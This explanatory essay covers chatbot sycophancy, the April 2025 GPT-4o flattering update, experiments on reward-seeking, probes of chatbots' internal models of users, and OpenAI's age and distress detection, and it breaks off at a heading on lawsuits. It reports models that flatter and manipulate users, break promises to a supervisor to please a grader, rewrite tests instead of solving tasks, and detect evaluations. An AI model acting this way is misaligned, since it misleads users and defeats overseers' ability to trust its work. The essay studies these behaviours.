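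In a two-step example with invented numbers, a writer shows an assistant two chapters of a novel, one after the other, and the assistant can criticise or praise each. The writer initially prefers criticism, giving it 3 points and praise 2. If the assistant praises the first chapter, the writer comes to prefer praise, and from then on gives praise 6 points and criticism 0.

| Responses to the two chapters | Approval as the writer gives it | Approval by the writer's original preferences |
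|---|---|---|
| Criticism, criticism | 3 + 3 = 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Criticism, praise | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Praise, criticism | 2 + 0 = 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Praise, praise | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

Praising both chapters earns the most approval, but it is the worst option by the writer's original standards. Praising the first chapter earns the assistant one point less than it could have received, but it makes the writer willing to give six points for praise of the second.

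An assistant that considered only the first chapter would choose criticism, since 3 is more than 2. That suggests keeping systems short-sighted, but Carroll and colleagues point out that this causes other problems. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Another idea is to judge everything by the person's original preferences. This gives the right result for the writer, but it can also keep people in beliefs that harm them. If someone comes to a therapy chatbot believing they deserve to be miserable, a system that followed their original preferences would reinforce that belief.

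It is also hard to say which changes count as manipulation. Suppose the writer was about to abandon the novel, and the praise gave them the confidence to finish it. The numbers could be the same, yet the praise now looks like help. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two stories described by the same equations, one in which a system turns a man into a conspiracy theorist and another in which an AI trainer gets a tired woman off the couch to exercise. They compared eight possible objectives, and each either permitted influence most people would object to or was so cautious that the best action was often to do nothing.

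A thumbs-up is also a weak signal because the user gives it after the response has already affected them. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human comparisons comes close to judging by a person's final preferences. By that measure, praising both chapters would score 6 + 6 = 12.

This is an argument about incentives, and there is little experimental evidence that chatbots learn to reshape people over long periods. The closest evidence comes from the setting in which the chatbot advised uncertain users, but those conversations lasted only two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly.

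### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after that study, OpenAI accidentally ran a much larger experiment. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began releasing an updated version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and by the following Tuesday it was finishing the withdrawal. OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

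The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

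For example, suppose a frank answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.5, while their scores on the thumbs signal are 0.5 and 0.9. If training adds the thumbs score at a fifth of its value, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.68. At three fifths, the flattering answer wins by 1.04 to 1.00, even though it still scores lower on the main signal.

These numbers are invented. OpenAI's two accounts don't give the real weights or any results from training the model without the thumbs data, if OpenAI tried that. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said only that the thumbs ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It was blunter in the shorter account, where it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

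OpenAI said it had seen cases in which stored memory about a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. In the later experiments with stored profiles, sycophancy rose a lot in some models and not at all in others, which is compatible with OpenAI's statement. OpenAI doesn't say what the memory-related change in the update was.

### Which checks missed it

The update passed OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching mirroring and emotional reliance but had not made that research part of the release process. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mainly covered harm by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable with ordinary users could pass.

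Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company chose to rely on the favourable numbers over their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check for this fault because it measured approval, partly through thumbs ratings. Training had just given those ratings more influence, so a model that had become too flattering was likely to score well. A provider needs at least one test where flattery can't raise the score, such as whether the model tells someone they behaved badly when they did.

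By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it started replacing the model with the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

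This was a provider's rollback of one model for everyone, and it did not return anybody's memory to an earlier state.

OpenAI caught the fault within days partly because the flattery was so easy to see. The chatbot in the laboratory study, which picked out 2% of its users, would have been much harder to catch. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same behavior there would have affected ten million people, and the other 98% would have noticed nothing. The average approval rate wouldn't have revealed the problem either. If half of all users normally approve of an answer, and approval among the 2% rises to 90%, the overall rate goes from 50% to 50.8%, which looks like a slight improvement.

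OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics are good, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The last change should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it isn't a complete answer, because a user who has come to prefer flattery may stay satisfied for a long time. In the example of the writer, praise became the better strategy only when the assistant planned beyond the first chapter.

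### What the withdrawn model left behind

People kept using ChatGPT for personal advice while the update was live, and their conversations stayed in their accounts after OpenAI withdrew it. ChatGPT already had a saved-memory tool, and earlier that month OpenAI had also begun letting it use past chats. The replacement model could therefore have drawn on text that the flattering version had written or encouraged.

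Suppose that on the Saturday a user described a plan to put their savings into a friend's restaurant, and ChatGPT told them it was brilliant. It might also have saved a note that the user "is investing in a restaurant and feels confident about it". On the Wednesday, the earlier weights would have been restored, but the note would still have been part of the model's picture of the user, with nothing to mark it as the product of a faulty update.

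In its two accounts, OpenAI doesn't mention conversations or memories from those days, or say whether it looked for affected notes, labelled them or told users to check them. It also doesn't say whether later training used people's ratings of the withdrawn model, which could have taught its successors some of the same flattery. No public account appears to answer these questions.

### Whether training still produces models that please their judges

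At least one developer has since become more cautious about using thumbs-up ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chatbots already in public use, reports that models of user approval were unsuitable for training the chatbot directly. Users often gave the thumbs-up to the final answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the approval model scored long answers above useful questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was exchanging pleasantries. The developers now use predicted approval only as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses. This reduces the pressure to flatter but doesn't remove it, since a flattering response can still rank higher.

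The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that the problem could grow with capability. It argues that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at inferring what a user already believes. If so, models that got better at reading users would also tailor their flattery more closely to each user's beliefs, unless training also changed how they used those inferences.

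Much of today's training uses automated graders, such as a program that checks whether code works. A model can learn to seek high scores from these graders, just as it can learn to seek users' approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a project by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this by changing what a model believed its grader would reward.

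They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. If a copy follows the leadership, it should be honest in the first case and finish the task in the second, and if it follows the grader, it should do the opposite. For any behaviour f, the measure is

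rate of f when the grader wants f and the other party doesn't − rate of f when the other party wants f and the grader doesn't

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences over the user's. The researchers needed the two to conflict because a model that has learned only the grader's preferences may treat them as the user's too. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because models can recognise a test that does this. In one transcript the researchers selected, GPT-5.5 recognised such a test and sided with the user.

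In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The researchers compared early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
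|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before it read the documents. So the documents about a grader who valued honesty made the larger difference, by getting the model to keep its word. The model's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward.

Across 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader over users, company leadership and even an invented European law also tended to grow during training. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone.

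Explicitly rewarding a model for cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to rewrite the tests instead of solving the problem. On a question of coding style, the average preference for the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These results are strong evidence that training can make a model more attentive to its grader, but they cover one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the rates are weak evidence of how the assistant OpenAI released behaves. The invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check. The grader was a program, so the experiment doesn't measure flattery of users, although Højmark and colleagues think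 researchers could use the same method to study other tendencies.

Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity suggested awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

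## Reading the user model inside the network: the dashboard experiment

Anthropic was able to suppress its models' representation of a grader because it can access the numbers they compute as they process text. Researchers with the same access to a chatbot can look for its representation of the user, which exists even if the chatbot has no stored memory.

Fernanda Viégas, a computer scientist at Harvard, came across a chatbot's user model by accident in 2023. She asked ChatGPT, in Portuguese, what to wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and began addressing her as a woman (Weaver, 2025, *Inside the Black Box*). She could see the guess about her gender because Portuguese grammar marks it. In English, she might have got the same advice without learning that it rested on a guess.

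She and her colleague Martin Wattenberg then led a team that showed such guesses on screen, in a dashboard described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The dashboard was the first demonstration of its kind, but it is now dated because its chatbot was Meta's Llama 2.

### How a probe reads a guess

The team needed conversations with users whose traits they already knew, and real conversations rarely come with that information. So they had language models play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. The labels were broad. For age, they were child, adolescent, adult and older adult.

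They ran these conversations through Llama 2 and recorded the numbers it computed at each layer. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict the label from the numbers:

p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers from one layer, and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into a probability. Training changes only θ, so the chatbot is unchanged.

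In an invented example with vectors of two numbers instead of thousands, a probe for "upper class" has θ = (2, −1) and a conversation produces x = (1.5, 1). The weighted sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 1 = 2, and σ(2) ≈ 0.88, so the dashboard would show 88% for "upper class".

On the synthetic conversations, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute, and 97% of the time for socioeconomic status.

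### Changing the guess

The same weights can also change the guess. The researchers add a multiple of θ to the network's numbers while it is processing the conversation:

x′ = x + αθ

In the example, α = −1 gives x′ = (−0.5, 2). The total falls from 2 to −3, and the probability of "upper class" falls from 88% to about 5%. If the chatbot's answer also changes, the numbers the probe reads have some influence on what the chatbot writes.

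Changing the network's representation of the user changed the chatbot's answers. In one of the paper's examples, the answer to a question about flights to Hawaii depended on how wealthy the network represented the user to be. In their 2025 follow-up on several open-weight models, Chen and colleagues repeated the intervention on 120 requests and found that it had the same effect as telling the chatbot the attribute. As they gradually raised the inferred socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the chatbot suggested rose gradually too.

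### What 19 students made of it

The dashboard, called TalkTuner, sat beside an ordinary chat window. It showed the guess for each attribute and its confidence level, and updated both as the conversation went on. Users could also override a guess and see how the answers changed.

Nineteen students used the dashboard while getting advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip and designing an exercise plan. Seven said the display made the system more transparent. Students used the controls to correct wrong guesses about themselves, and to pose as somebody else and see what that person would be told. Some found biased behaviour this way, which would be hard for ordinary users because they see only the answers given to them.

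The display made some users uneasy. One student described "an uncomfortable element" in having an AI analyse who they were behind the screen. According to Weaver, some felt validated and others felt watched, and wrong guesses also alarmed people. But another student said that if the user model was always there, they would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

A study of nineteen students can't show how the public would react. A much larger experiment, *Multi-turn neural transparency*, randomly assigned 246 people to chat with or without a live display of the chatbot's own personality traits. Those with the display judged the traits more accurately, and a display that updated at every turn improved overall judgements more than a static one. So people can learn something from charts of a network's activity. But reading that a chatbot has classed you as poor is more personal than reading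 that it is being flattering.

### A picture of the user, or of the user's words?

The 94–98% accuracy is much weaker evidence that Llama 2 had a detailed picture of its users than it appears to be. The team saw the problem early. In a talk, Viégas (2024) gave the example of the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe predicts a wealthy user, but it may have detected only that the word "Rolls-Royce" is associated with wealth.

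Two years later, Garg tested this in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) by training a classifier on short sequences of words and characters from the same conversations, without access to the network. The classifier reached 92–98% accuracy, and all the original accuracy figures for reading the user fell within its margin of error. The simulated users' writing revealed their attributes clearly enough for a program to identify them without a language model.

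Garg proposes judging a probe by how much of the remaining gap it closes:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score a classifier gets from the text alone, and the ceiling is the best possible score. For detecting whether a translated sentence is true, the text classifier scored 0.49 and the probes scored 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, the probes closed 94% of the gap (0.48/0.51). For user attributes, the text classifier already scores close to the ceiling, so probes have little room to do better. Garg concludes that the probe accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model, which seems right.

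Chen and colleagues also ran a better test, using real text. They applied probes trained on synthetic conversations to comments by Reddit users, and the probes identified the writer's stated gender 89.5% of the time. This is impressive, but men and women differ in vocabulary on Reddit too, so the result needs the same comparison with a text classifier.

Other attributes are harder to guess. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi K2.6, a frontier model, to assign demographic labels to users from their conversations. The model did no better than always giving the most common label, except on gender and English proficiency. Probes on two other model families generally beat that baseline in some later layers.

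Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on obvious cues barely work on natural conversations. They added a cue about the user before ordinary requests, trained probes on these prompts, and tested whether the probes could identify what the model inferred from natural text. The scores below are ranges across three models. They account for both missed and false identifications, and a perfect score is 1.

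| Probes trained on | Score on messages with obvious cues | Score on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| The model's guesses in natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |

A dashboard built on the probes in the first row would look impressive in a demonstration but mislead its users. A low score can also mislead. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's performance also depends on how many examples it has and how many of them carry evidence about the attribute. An auditor with a weak test could therefore clear a model that holds the information.

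### Information the model has but doesn't use

Even if the probe has found a guess about the user, the model may not use that guess, and its answers could be the same whatever the guess was.

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) rewrote 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles. One was more direct, and the other had features that linguists find more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we". The models tended to answer the second style in plainer and less formal language than the first for the same task. Signing the request with a man's or a woman's name had no such effect. Yet inside a small Llama model, the researchers found that the gender of the name was encoded in nearly the same places as the writing style.

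So a dashboard could correctly display "female" because of a signature that made no difference to the email. A woman who wrote in that style would still get the plainer email if she hid her name, and so would a man who wrote that way.

*Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* describes an experiment in which a model strongly encoded the user's age but defaulted to "child" when asked. Pushing the internal numbers towards the correct age group made the model more accurate at stating the age and at a task that depended on it. Before the push, the model had not been making full use of the age information it already encoded.

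Intervention is therefore the main reply to the objection that probes detect only unused information. Like the experiments with profiles, it needs a control. When Holmov and colleagues pushed the models' activations in random directions, 13% of the targeted guesses flipped in Llama and 27% in Qwen. Their method flipped many more in both models.

Changing the representation on purpose can show that it is able to affect an answer, but not how much it affected an answer given when nobody intervened. Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring that with causal mediation analysis. They measure how far a cue in the text moves the model's internal guess about the user, and then how far moving the guess changes the answer. They think the user model does play a causal part, but a dashboard that shows only the guess doesn't show how much the guess changes the answer.

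### Show what is true, or what the model acts on?

Developers normally check a probe's output against the facts about the user. This may be the wrong check for a dashboard. A probe could correctly detect that a user is a woman while the chatbot answers her as if she were a man. The dashboard would then misreport the chatbot's assumption, but she would see the correct gender and have no reason to use the controls.

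Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, therefore test against what they call revealed beliefs, by asking a follow-up question whose answer shows what the model has assumed about the user. If a model tells someone to renew their driving licence in Tokyo, it is treating them as a resident of Japan. They then train a decoder, a second language model that takes the first model's internal numbers as input and answers questions such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

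In real conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched the user's actual gender 61% of the time and the gender the model acted on 73% of the time. It predicted the model's behaviour better than a probe trained on the users' real gender did. The result covers only gender, because the researchers couldn't find unbiased follow-up questions for the other attributes. For instance, the model nearly always made the main character female when asked to write a story about the user.

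Asking the chatbot what it has inferred about the user would be much easier. This worked fairly well with the 8B model, whose answers matched the user's real gender 56% of the time. With the 70B model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while answers to direct questions were right only 26% or 6% of the time, depending on how the researchers worded them. Choi and colleagues suspect that asking becomes less reliable as models become more capable, though two models are weak evidence of a trend.

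A decoder that took its numbers from a single layer was often good enough for reading the user model. When the researchers used it for steering, its reading changed to the new value, but the chatbot's behaviour mostly stayed the same. A user who moved a slider built on such a decoder would see the display change and wrongly assume that the answers had changed too.

### Emotion, intent and identity

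The 2024 dashboard covered demographic facts but not what a user feels or wants. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found that language models encode emotion along a small number of internal directions, but it studied emotion in text, which may differ from what the writer feels. For example, someone who types "My sister is furious with me" is describing anger but may be frightened or amused.

The 13 attributes that Holmov and colleagues studied include the user's perceived emotional state, with six options from neutral to excited, and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. They also include education and how sophisticated the user's reasoning seems, which are rough proxies for what the user knows. Changing the inferred intent changed how often a model refused harmful requests.

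When the models had little evidence about a user, they defaulted to a middle-income European man who was apolitical, calm and harmless. They were confident only that the user was harmless. If a user differs from this default, a short conversation may not provide enough evidence to correct it.

Researchers have learned more about how closed models respond to a user's identity than to any other user attribute. Zhong and colleagues compared 24 models from six families and found that 22 were less confident in their own predicted behaviour when the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, than when the user was an ordinary person. The drop was statistically significant in 16 models.

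### Whose categories?

A probe can only choose among the options its designers gave it. Chen and colleagues began with a non-binary category for gender but removed it because the synthetic data, and the probes trained on it, confused being non-binary with sexual orientation. Removing a bad category was reasonable, but the dashboard would then show a non-binary user as a man or a woman. Similarly, it can describe a user's finances only as lower, middle or upper. Participants at a workshop that Weaver describes complained that some probes reflected stereotypes more than insight.

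One partial remedy is to let the probe abstain. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) gave each of its probes a "no information" option, so that a message with no clue to the user's age needn't produce an age. Another is to replace the fixed list with open-ended questions, as the decoder built by Choi and colleagues does. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a system that first turns a network's activity into a list of concepts and then answers questions from that list. Open-ended questions make it easier to find a guess nobody thought to look for, such as that the user is paranoid. But the user then relies on a second language model to describe the first, and its answers can be fluent but wrong.

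### Who gets to look

A percentage beside the label "lower class" can hurt, and it can also seem more exact than the evidence allows. Hiding the display avoids this, but the system still uses the guess. It is probably better to let people open the display when they want to and tell them how often the guess is wrong. The possibility of misuse also came up at the workshop. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, whom Weaver quotes, imagines a car dealership's chatbot that has inferred how much a buyer is ready to spend. Seeing that guess would be useful to the buyer, but the dealer would pay more for it.

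At present, the company that supplies a model is more likely than outsiders to have a dashboard for it, because probes need the network's internal numbers. Outsiders can get these from open-weight models but not from the closed models that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Results from open models carry over only partly. When Holmov and colleagues mapped one model's user representations onto another's, the second model's guess changed to match the first's in 53–54% of cases where the two had disagreed, compared with 30% for a random mapping. All three models they used were small and similar in size.

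Outsiders can still compare a closed model's answers under different user identities, as Zhong and colleagues did. This can show that a cue affects the answers, but not what the model inferred about the user from it. Models' written reasoning is becoming less useful for finding that out. In the tests with Askell's identity, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30% of its reasoning traces. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in fewer than 3%, although their behaviour still shifted.

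Providers could run the probes themselves and show users the results. ChatGPT's memory summary and Muse's files show stored text instead. In December 2025, Weaver still described TalkTuner as a prototype.

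## Guessing age and distress in order to protect the user

The guesses on the TalkTuner dashboard were a by-product of answering questions. Providers also try to guess some things on purpose, mainly age and distress, because a chatbot that misses them can do harm. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has gone two nights without sleep, believes they are invincible, and cheerfully says they can drive day and night. ChatGPT might treat this as play and respond with curiosity. The user hasn't said that anything is wrong, so the system has to infer the danger before it can tell them to rest.

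In the same post, from August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mentioned suicidal intent, but many messages later give them an answer its training should have prevented. OpenAI also found that the classifiers meant to block harmful content sometimes underestimated how serious it was.

### What OpenAI added

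In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context. Later that month, *Introducing parental controls* (2025) announced controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts. OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026).

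In May 2026 OpenAI added two measures. The first, announced in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), lets an adult user name someone for the company to alert if the user seems to be in danger. The second, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), uses "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one chat to another. In August, OpenAI combined the protections for minors and added alerts about eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

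| Measure | Signal | What changes | What OpenAI says it tells the user | How to contest a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model routing | Sensitive or emotional content in a message | Another model answers | Which model is active, if the user asks | No route described |
| Age prediction | Topics, hours and patterns of use, age of the account, stated age | Less sensitive content, some limits on features, no adverts | An email and a prompt when a new prediction moves an adult's account; the age category in settings | Selfie or identity document |
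| Parental alert | Signs of self-harm or an eating disorder, or a ban over violence, on a linked account | A message to the parent | That linking allows alerts; no notice to the teenager at the time described | No route described, but either side can unlink |
| Trusted Contact | Signs of serious self-harm risk in an adult who has opted in | A message to the chosen person | A warning that the contact may hear from OpenAI | No route described, but the user can remove the contact |
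| Safety summary | Earlier signs of self-harm or harm to others | More cautious replies in later chats | No notice described | No route described |

Routing provoked complaints almost immediately. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" from people using GPT-4o. He said the system switches models one message at a time, and only temporarily. Users can ask which model is active, but they have to suspect a switch before they would think to ask. Someone writing a sad short story may notice only that the assistant has become unusually cautious partway through.

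### Why most alarms can be false

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common these signs were:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, and the suicide figure for messages also includes less explicit signs. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly. If the 0.15% rate still holds, 1.5 million people a week would show possible signs of suicidal planning on a service with a billion weekly users.

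Finding them is hard because they are so rare. OpenAI hasn't published the error rates of its distress detectors, so the following figures are purely illustrative. Suppose a detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the people who show these signs, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly leaves alone 99% of those who don't. Among a million users, 1,500 show the signs, and the detector flags 1,425 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. The share of flags that are correct is

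1,425 / (1,425 + 9,985) = 12.5%

or about one in eight. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The company could make the detector stricter, but it would then miss more people. With another set of invented error rates, the choice for the same million users might look like this:

| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | People missed | Share of flags that are correct |
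|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: 95% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 1,425 | 9,985 | 75 | 12.5% |
| Strict: 70% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 1,050 | 999 | 450 | 51% |

Which detector is better depends on what happens after a flag. If ChatGPT merely adds a hotline number, the cautious detector seems clearly better. About 10,000 people see a line they didn't need, and 375 more people in danger get a number they might call. If the system instead alerts a parent or the police, the cautious detector causes about 10,000 false alarms. Since one flag in eight is correct, there are seven false alerts for each correct one, and alerting is worthwhile only if a correct alert does more than seven times as much good as a false one does harm. That might be true when a life is at stake, but a provider has to make that case separately for each kind of response.

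Routing a message to a different model falls between these extremes. It does the user little harm on any one occasion, but a smaller share of messages than of users show the signs. If 0.05% of messages show them, the cautious detector would be right about once in 22 flags. A writer, a nurse or someone grieving could trigger it repeatedly.

False alarms can also distort the prevalence estimates. The cautious detector flags 1.14% of users, more than seven times the true share in the example, so OpenAI would have to correct for false alarms or check samples by hand rather than simply count flags.

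OpenAI has published more about how its models respond to distress than about how often it detects distress. In automated tests on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of response 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower. The clinicians who rated responses agreed only 71–77% of the time, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret.

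### Telling a parent or a friend

OpenAI has a small team of trained people review a case before it alerts anyone outside the conversation. This should remove many false alarms. If reviewers in the example passed on 90% of the cautious detector's correct flags and 10% of its false ones, 56% of the resulting alerts would be right. OpenAI still expects some mistakes, but when it announced parental alerts, it argued that "it's better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent.

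A correct alert can also do harm. Outside testers used a persona named Amara, a 14-year-old who talks about suicide and lives with an abusive father. If her father is the linked parent, an accurate alert about her state goes to the person she is afraid of. OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that parents can't read conversations and receive only what they need to support the teenager's safety. Amara's father wouldn't see her messages, but he could still learn that she has been talking about suicide.

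ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature handles this better. An adult user chooses the contact in advance. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify that person, and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation themselves. OpenAI aims to review each case within an hour. The contact learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but doesn't see the chat. The feature protects only people who have someone to name and have already set it up.

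OpenAI has been more reluctant to involve the police. In August 2025 it said it didn't refer self-harm cases to them because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. But reviewers could ban users who threatened other people, and might call the police if the danger was imminent. A month later OpenAI was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager whose parent it couldn't reach.

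Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* project, part of the children's media charity Common Sense Media, tried to find out what triggers a parental alert. They made more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent, and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. Weeks of other testing produced four alerts. Two came before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other after three days. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on those subjects.

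The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations and not on how serious a message is. Its evidence suggests this but doesn't rule out other explanations. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the new accounts hadn't been linked that long, but others had and still produced no alerts. The new accounts were also on the free plan, while those that produced alerts were paid. Whatever the cause, a parent who links an account in the evening may not get an alert that night, even if a message warrants one.

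AI mental-health apps made for teenagers respond more drastically. In the same organisation's tests, explicit disclosures to these apps led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. Base rates partly explain the difference. If one in ten users of such an app were in crisis, 91% of the flags from the cautious detector in the example would be correct, so few phone calls would be false alarms. General chatbots have a lower base rate. Common Sense Media (2025) also found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all consistently failed to recognise mental-health conditions that affect young people, although they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide.

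### Adults taken for children, and children for adults

Age prediction gives users more information and a better remedy than the other measures. According to OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, users can see in their settings whether ChatGPT treats them as under 18. If a new prediction moves an adult's account into that category, they can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, and OpenAI then stops predicting it. But the settings show only the category, so a user can't tell whether the topics they discussed or their late-night use led to it.

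The stricter settings reduce content such as sexual, romantic or violent role-play and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. OpenAI applies them by default when it isn't sure of someone's age. The system can also override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. It has to do this to catch children who lied, but it means an adult can't settle the matter by giving their real age.

Some adults resent having to prove their age more than they resent the restrictions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports complaints from paying subscribers who were put in teen mode. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one wrote. OpenAI says that it never receives the selfie or identity document and that Persona deletes them within seven days, but OpenAI does receive a date of birth or an age estimate. To correct a wrong guess, the user therefore has to disclose more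 reliable information about their age. TechRadar adds that YouTube's and Instagram's age-estimation tools have drawn similar complaints.

One error rate has been reported in the other direction. The system took minors for adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Sherwood News summarised in March 2026. OpenAI had planned to rely on age estimates for an "Adult Mode" that would allow erotica. The Decoder, citing the same investigation, reported that OpenAI's own wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because they expected minors to find a way in. OpenAI postponed the feature.

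OpenAI hasn't published how often its system mistakes adults for minors. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and that the system misses 12% of them and misjudges 2% of adults. It would leave 12 minors in the adult version and put 18 adults in the teenage one. Of the 106 accounts in the teenage version, 88 (83%) would belong to minors. Because minors are more common than users planning suicide, a mediocre age detector's flags can be correct more often than those of a very good detector of suicidal planning.

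In practice the system may miss more. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that he and other testers at the institute sent about 1,000 messages over a week from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned starting puberty, locker combinations and homework, and eventually wrote outright that they were 13. ChatGPT replied, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing," but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

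A repeated statement of age would at least justify asking the user about it, even though a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns, and adults do write as 13-year-olds in fiction. The stated age was available to the model that wrote the reply, but the part of the product that chooses the protections apparently didn't act on it.

Teen mode had mixed results even when it was on. After the launch, ChatGPT encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult more often, but it named a hotline in 23% of its replies to messages that psychiatrists had judged to need a crisis resource, down from 33% before. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new settings may not have caused the drop.

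### The lawsuits

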